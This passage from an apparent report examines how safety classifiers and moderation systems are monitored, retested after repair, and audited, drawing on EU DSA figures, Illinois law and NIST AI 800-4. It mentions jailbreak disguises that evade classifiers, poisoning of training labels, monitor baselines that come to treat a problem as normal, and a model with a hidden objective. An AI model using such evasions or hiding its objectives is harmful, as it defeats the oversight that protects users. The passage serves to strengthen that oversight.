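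The comparison favors the updated classifier because Sangfor chose threats that its own classifier had missed and then trained on them. Some of the gap also comes from a difference in policy, since a classifier not meant to judge claims about territory will score badly on them. Ming and colleagues held the 30 or so starting examples out of the tests and added three test sets built from published attacks. On the published classical Chinese attack, the updated classifier scored 94.0 and the best static one 79.4. On the other two, static classifiers did about as well (97.8 against 97.1, and 91.4 against 92.4). The updates clearly fixed Sangfor's own problems, but the results are weaker evidence that the classifier now resists attacks better than others do.

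The updates barely weakened the classifier's older skills. After the sixth update, the score on each of the five earlier threats was within 0.6 points of its level right after that threat's own update. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored higher than the original on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth, where it had been about 3 points lower midway through the updates. Training on all the old data every time probably explains much of this. It also guards against the slow decline that the release rule would allow, since the rule compares each version with the previous one, as does the repair loop of Regime-Conditional Verification.

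Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot detect misuse spread over a long conversation.

### Testing the repair on new examples

A repaired classifier will almost always do well on the examples that prompted the repair, even if it is no better than the old one. Suppose two versions each miss 50 of 1,000 violations, and their misses are unrelated. The new version will catch about 95% of the 50 violations that the old one missed, but it will also miss about as many that the old one caught. If engineers trained the new version on those 50 misses, its score on them is even less informative.

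The new classifier for Fable 5 blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that Anthropic closed that gap, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles variations on the technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the announcement gives no figures from those tests.

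A fuller retest would use:

- later examples of the same disguise, which nobody used in training;
- the frozen test list and examples of every earlier failure;
- harmless requests in the same style and on the same subjects;
- fresh attempts by a red team to beat the repaired version.

The retest needs many later examples. If the classifier catches all of 20 held-back examples, its miss rate on the disguise could still be as high as 14%.

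Sangfor's fifth update shows why the red team is needed too. An extra stage of training raised the scores on all five threats the company knew about, but lowered the score on the mathematical disguise, which the system hadn't yet dealt with, from 73.2 to 68.7. These results come from a single training run and may be partly due to chance, but a retest limited to known threats would have shown only improvement.

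### Resetting the monitor

A retrained classifier gives different scores, so a monitor that compares them with the old reference may raise an alarm on the first day. The operator needs a new reference, and the easy way to get one is to record a week of current traffic. If that week still contains the problem, the monitor will treat the problem as normal.

Suppose the invented service raises an alarm when estimated daily misses reach twice their usual number. If the usual number is 50, the alarm goes off at 100. If the operator resets the usual number to 200 during the week with 200 misses a day, the next alarm doesn't go off until misses reach 400 a day, when recall is down to 60%.

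For a score monitor, a safer reference is the new classifier's scores on stored traffic from before the problem began. The operator can only compute these if it still has that traffic. If it keeps traffic for 30 days and a problem goes unnoticed for six weeks, all the stored traffic dates from after the problem began. For error rates, the operator should tie the alarm limit to the level it promised, so that a bad month can't change the limit.

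Ming and colleagues recompute their system's novelty limit after every round, so that a kind of harm no longer counts as unfamiliar once the classifier has learned it. This is sensible, but if a later version forgets that kind of harm, only the tests on earlier threats would reveal it, because the novelty check would still treat it as familiar.

Their system also waits for a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make the system harder to poison. Someone who got harmful text labeled "harmless" into the training data would teach the classifier to let such text through.

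### Revising the claim

The last step is to change the written claim, even if the repair went well. The invented service might add this to its record (all details are illustrative):

> On 3 November 2026 the company withdrew its claim that the classifier flags at least 95% of violating exchanges. An audit had estimated 200 misses a day instead of 50. The score on the frozen list had not changed, and relabelling old items revealed no fault in the labels. About a fifth of violations used a disguise that was missing from the test, and version 3.2 flagged only 20% of those. The company lowered the threshold to 0.40 the same day, and on 6 November it switched to version 3.3, which has a new threshold. Version 3.3 flagged 270 of 300 later examples of the disguise that nobody had used in training (90%, with an interval of 86% to 93% if the examples are independent). It still flags 95% of the frozen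 list, and its false-positive rate is 0.6%, up from 0.5%. If a fifth of violations use the disguise, recall is about 94%. Using the lower ends of the two intervals gives about 87%, so the company now claims a recall of at least 85% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.7%. A red team will attack version 3.3 until 20 November. The claim expires on 6 February 2027, or sooner if the red team finds a universal jailbreak or the disguise exceeds 40% of violations.

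The new claim is weaker than the old one, although the repaired classifier is nearly as good as the original was thought to be. The old test never supported a claim of 95%, since its interval went down to 87.5%, and the alarm gave the company a reason to correct that claim too. The old entry should stay in the record. If several entries in a year list disguises missing from the test as the cause, the company probably needs a better way of finding test items more than another round of retraining.

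## What regulators and outside reviewers can check

Everything in the invented service's record comes from the service itself. An outsider could run a test list through the public chatbot, but checking a claim about live traffic requires the traffic, the labels and the classifier's decisions, which normally only the company has. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what the law requires companies to publish or show to an auditor.

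### What platforms have to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Small firms are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language.

The DSA itself doesn't specify which indicators to use. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the figures published under this duty essentially meaningless and argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly addresses this criticism with a common template, which large platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall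 for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. They must also describe how they calculated these figures and give some measure of how much violating content people saw. Every version of a report has to stay public for at least five years, so a platform can't quietly replace an old figure.

The instructions for these fields don't require a sample size, a confidence interval or the rate at which labellers disagreed, so a platform can report a recall of 93% without disclosing whether it labelled a hundred items or a million.

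They also define recall oddly, asking for it "for automatically removed content". A set of removed items contains no misses, so recall on it would always be 100%. Platforms therefore have to decide for themselves which other violations to count, and they seem to have made very different choices.

### Testing the published figures

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in the new template from eight platforms. An outsider can learn something from the three figures together that none of them shows alone. If all three describe the same set of items, then

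share of items that violate = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The numerator is the share of decisions that are wrong, and the denominator is the number of errors per violation, with misses as the first term and false flags as the second. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from the platforms, and the last is calculated with the formula, allowing for rounding.

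| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95% to 98% |
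| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Surely fewer than three quarters of all posts on X violate its rules, so X, Pinterest and TikTok presumably measured their systems on content already flagged as suspicious, or on a test set full of violations. A recall of 98.7% on such items leaves out the violations that nobody suspected. Facebook's 52% may therefore come from a harder, more realistic test rather than a worse classifier, and anyone who ranked the platforms by recall could penalize the most candid one.

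Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least 88%. Snapchat may have averaged each figure over several systems, in which case the formula might not hold even if every figure were correct. The other platforms may have done the same, so the last column is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that any figure is false.

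YouTube's accuracy is no better than that of a system that never flags anything. One possible explanation for its recall is that YouTube counted only removals made without human involvement. Violations that a classifier sent to human reviewers would then count as misses.

Meta also publishes an error rate for Facebook outside the EU template. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports mistaken removals as a share of removals and as a share of all content. More than 90% of Facebook's removals were correct, so up to 10% were wrong. Across Facebook and Instagram together, wrong removals were less than 0.1% of all content that people produced. The second figure looks a hundred times better mainly because nearly all content is harmless and stays up.

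Meta's headline error rate covers wrongly flagged content, but neither of the company's figures covers missed violations. Going by the EU figures of 96% precision and 52% recall, Facebook's automated systems would catch 520 of every 1,000 violations, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless items. The 96% and the 90% needn't agree, since the first describes automated moderation under the EU rules and the second describes removals worldwide.

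Meta's figure covers more than overturned removals. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the EU, but a count of reversals depends on who appeals. If 10 of every 100 removals are wrong and two of the ten affected users appeal and win, the reversal rate is 2% while the error rate is 10%. Davy shows that reversals can still be a useful warning. When Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, successful appeals more than doubled although the total number of appeals stayed level.

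Nobody outside Meta can repeat the precision measurement. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms must record the reasons for each moderation decision, and the eight platforms added 630 million records in the second half of 2025. These records contain only metadata and can't be traced back to the posts, so a researcher can't draw a sample of removals and relabel it. Comparing Meta's figures over time may also get harder. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company will start using AI to measure the prevalence of violating content, so the next change in reported prevalence could come from the new method.

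Outsiders can check whether a company's disclosures agree with each other. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does this for Instagram, treating inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. Trujillo and colleagues did it for all eight platforms. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions, excluding ads, that YouTube took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains only 170,000. X reported making nearly all the decisions in its database entries without automation and on the same day that users posted the content, which the researchers consider implausible. Such checks are good at finding record-keeping errors, but they can't detect a recall figure that is wrong in the same way in every disclosure.

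### What auditors of AI developers will get to see

AI developers face different rules, which mostly concern how they manage risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Those who sign it agree to keep monitoring their models after release and to report on risks and serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. Signatories must explain their methods to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but the code doesn't require a standard measure such as a classifier's recall.

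The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules for this, which took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it protects confidential information.

Illinois will require an independent audit every year, unlike California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the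 auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor's report must describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information reviewed. The law doesn't require error rates for safety classifiers or any statement of how uncertain those rates are.

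The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the developer promised quarterly tests of a weapons classifier in its framework, the auditor can find out whether they happened. But a fall in the classifier's recall from 95% to 60% might not count as a deviation if the developer never promised a particular recall. A classifier for spam or for images of child abuse would probably fall outside the audit, because the law covers only incidents that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

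The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should discourage developers from publishing a recall figure they know to be wrong. It may also encourage them to publish no figure, since a vague statement is harder to prove false.

### NIST's map of the problems

A regulator who wanted to require more would have trouble finding an agreed method to cite. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out the difficulties for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their work in March as NIST AI 800-4. They started from 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. By the end they had reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted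 the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This gave six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides consistent service;
- human factors, or whether its output is of high quality and people can understand it;
- security against attacks and misuse;
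- compliance with laws and other rules;
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes human flourishing.

Falling recall in a safety classifier is both a functionality problem and a security problem. If a company assigns functionality and security to different teams, each team might assume that the other is measuring recall.

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists detecting drift and degraded performance as a barrier and the lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools as a gap. Participants also said it was often unclear what to monitor. They asked how to combine human annotation with AI judges when labeling, and according to one of the reviewed papers, people may not keep up with live monitoring at scale. One participant called measuring uncertainty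 in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

These are the opinions of workshop participants, and the number of comments on a subject is a poor guide to how serious it is. NIST AI 800-4 documents problems but sets no requirements for companies to meet. It also leaves open how monitoring relates to auditing.

### What companies withhold, and who could look instead

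Developers have decent reasons to withhold some details. A table of recall by type of disguise would show attackers which disguise to use. Logs contain personal data and customers' business secrets. Illinois lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they normally have to say what kind of information they removed and why.

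A reviewer can't test an argument without its key numbers. Anthropic published its ASL-3 report only in redacted form, and Pinterest explains how it measures prevalence but withholds the actual levels. Readers can judge whether each method makes sense, but not whether the results are good enough.

Many of the numbers a reviewer needs would be of little use to an attacker. It's hard to see how anyone could exploit the size of a test sample, the width of a confidence interval, the date of the last audit or how often labellers disagreed. Overall recall is more sensitive, but an operator could publish it as a range or wait until it has fixed a known bypass. A company may still want to hide a poor figure because it's embarrassing, but that isn't a safety reason.

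For details that really are dangerous, the usual proposal is a confidential audit, in which one trusted outsider reads everything and the public sees only the verdict. An experiment that Rao and colleagues cite suggests that the auditor's access matters a great deal. Several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Only one team lacked the data, and finding a hidden objective is a different task from checking a recall figure, but the result suggests that an auditor who gets only redacted documents may miss the main problem.

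Large platforms already undergo independent audits under the DSA. Zornetta (2026) regards these audits as one of the law's most significant answers to disclosures that nobody can verify. The audits make companies respond in writing. For example, Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) goes through recommendations on how the company handles users' notices and assesses risks. But Davy finds that the first audit reports hardly discuss how to measure whether moderation works. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm with an interest in audits, found that two designated platforms, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. These sources give evidence that audits can improve procedures, but not yet that audits find what classifiers miss.

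Auditor independence is also a weak point. The Illinois law bars financial ties between developer and auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Another proposal is to place evaluators inside the company all year. An annual auditor mostly reads about decisions after the fact, whereas resident evaluators could choose which traffic to sample from what the classifier had passed, label it under the company's privacy rules, and check whether alarms led to the promised response. But they would depend on the company for access and work next to the people they judge, so they would need a guaranteed right to report to someone outside.

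There is little evidence for this arrangement. When Anthropic reviewed its own risk report, a model with access to internal records found one section too reassuring. This shows that access to records can expose overstatement, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and the company decided whether to publish the criticism. In the US government's tests of Fable 5's safeguards, the testers were outsiders, but Anthropic's announcement reported their favourable verdict without any figures.

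Auditors and resident evaluators could both safely publish more than a verdict. For the invented service, an evaluator might sign a statement that they personally sampled 10,000 exchanges that the classifier had passed, that two reviewers labelled each one, that recall was at least 85% with 95% confidence, and that every trigger that quarter received a response. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this statement, and a regulator could compare it with the next quarter's.
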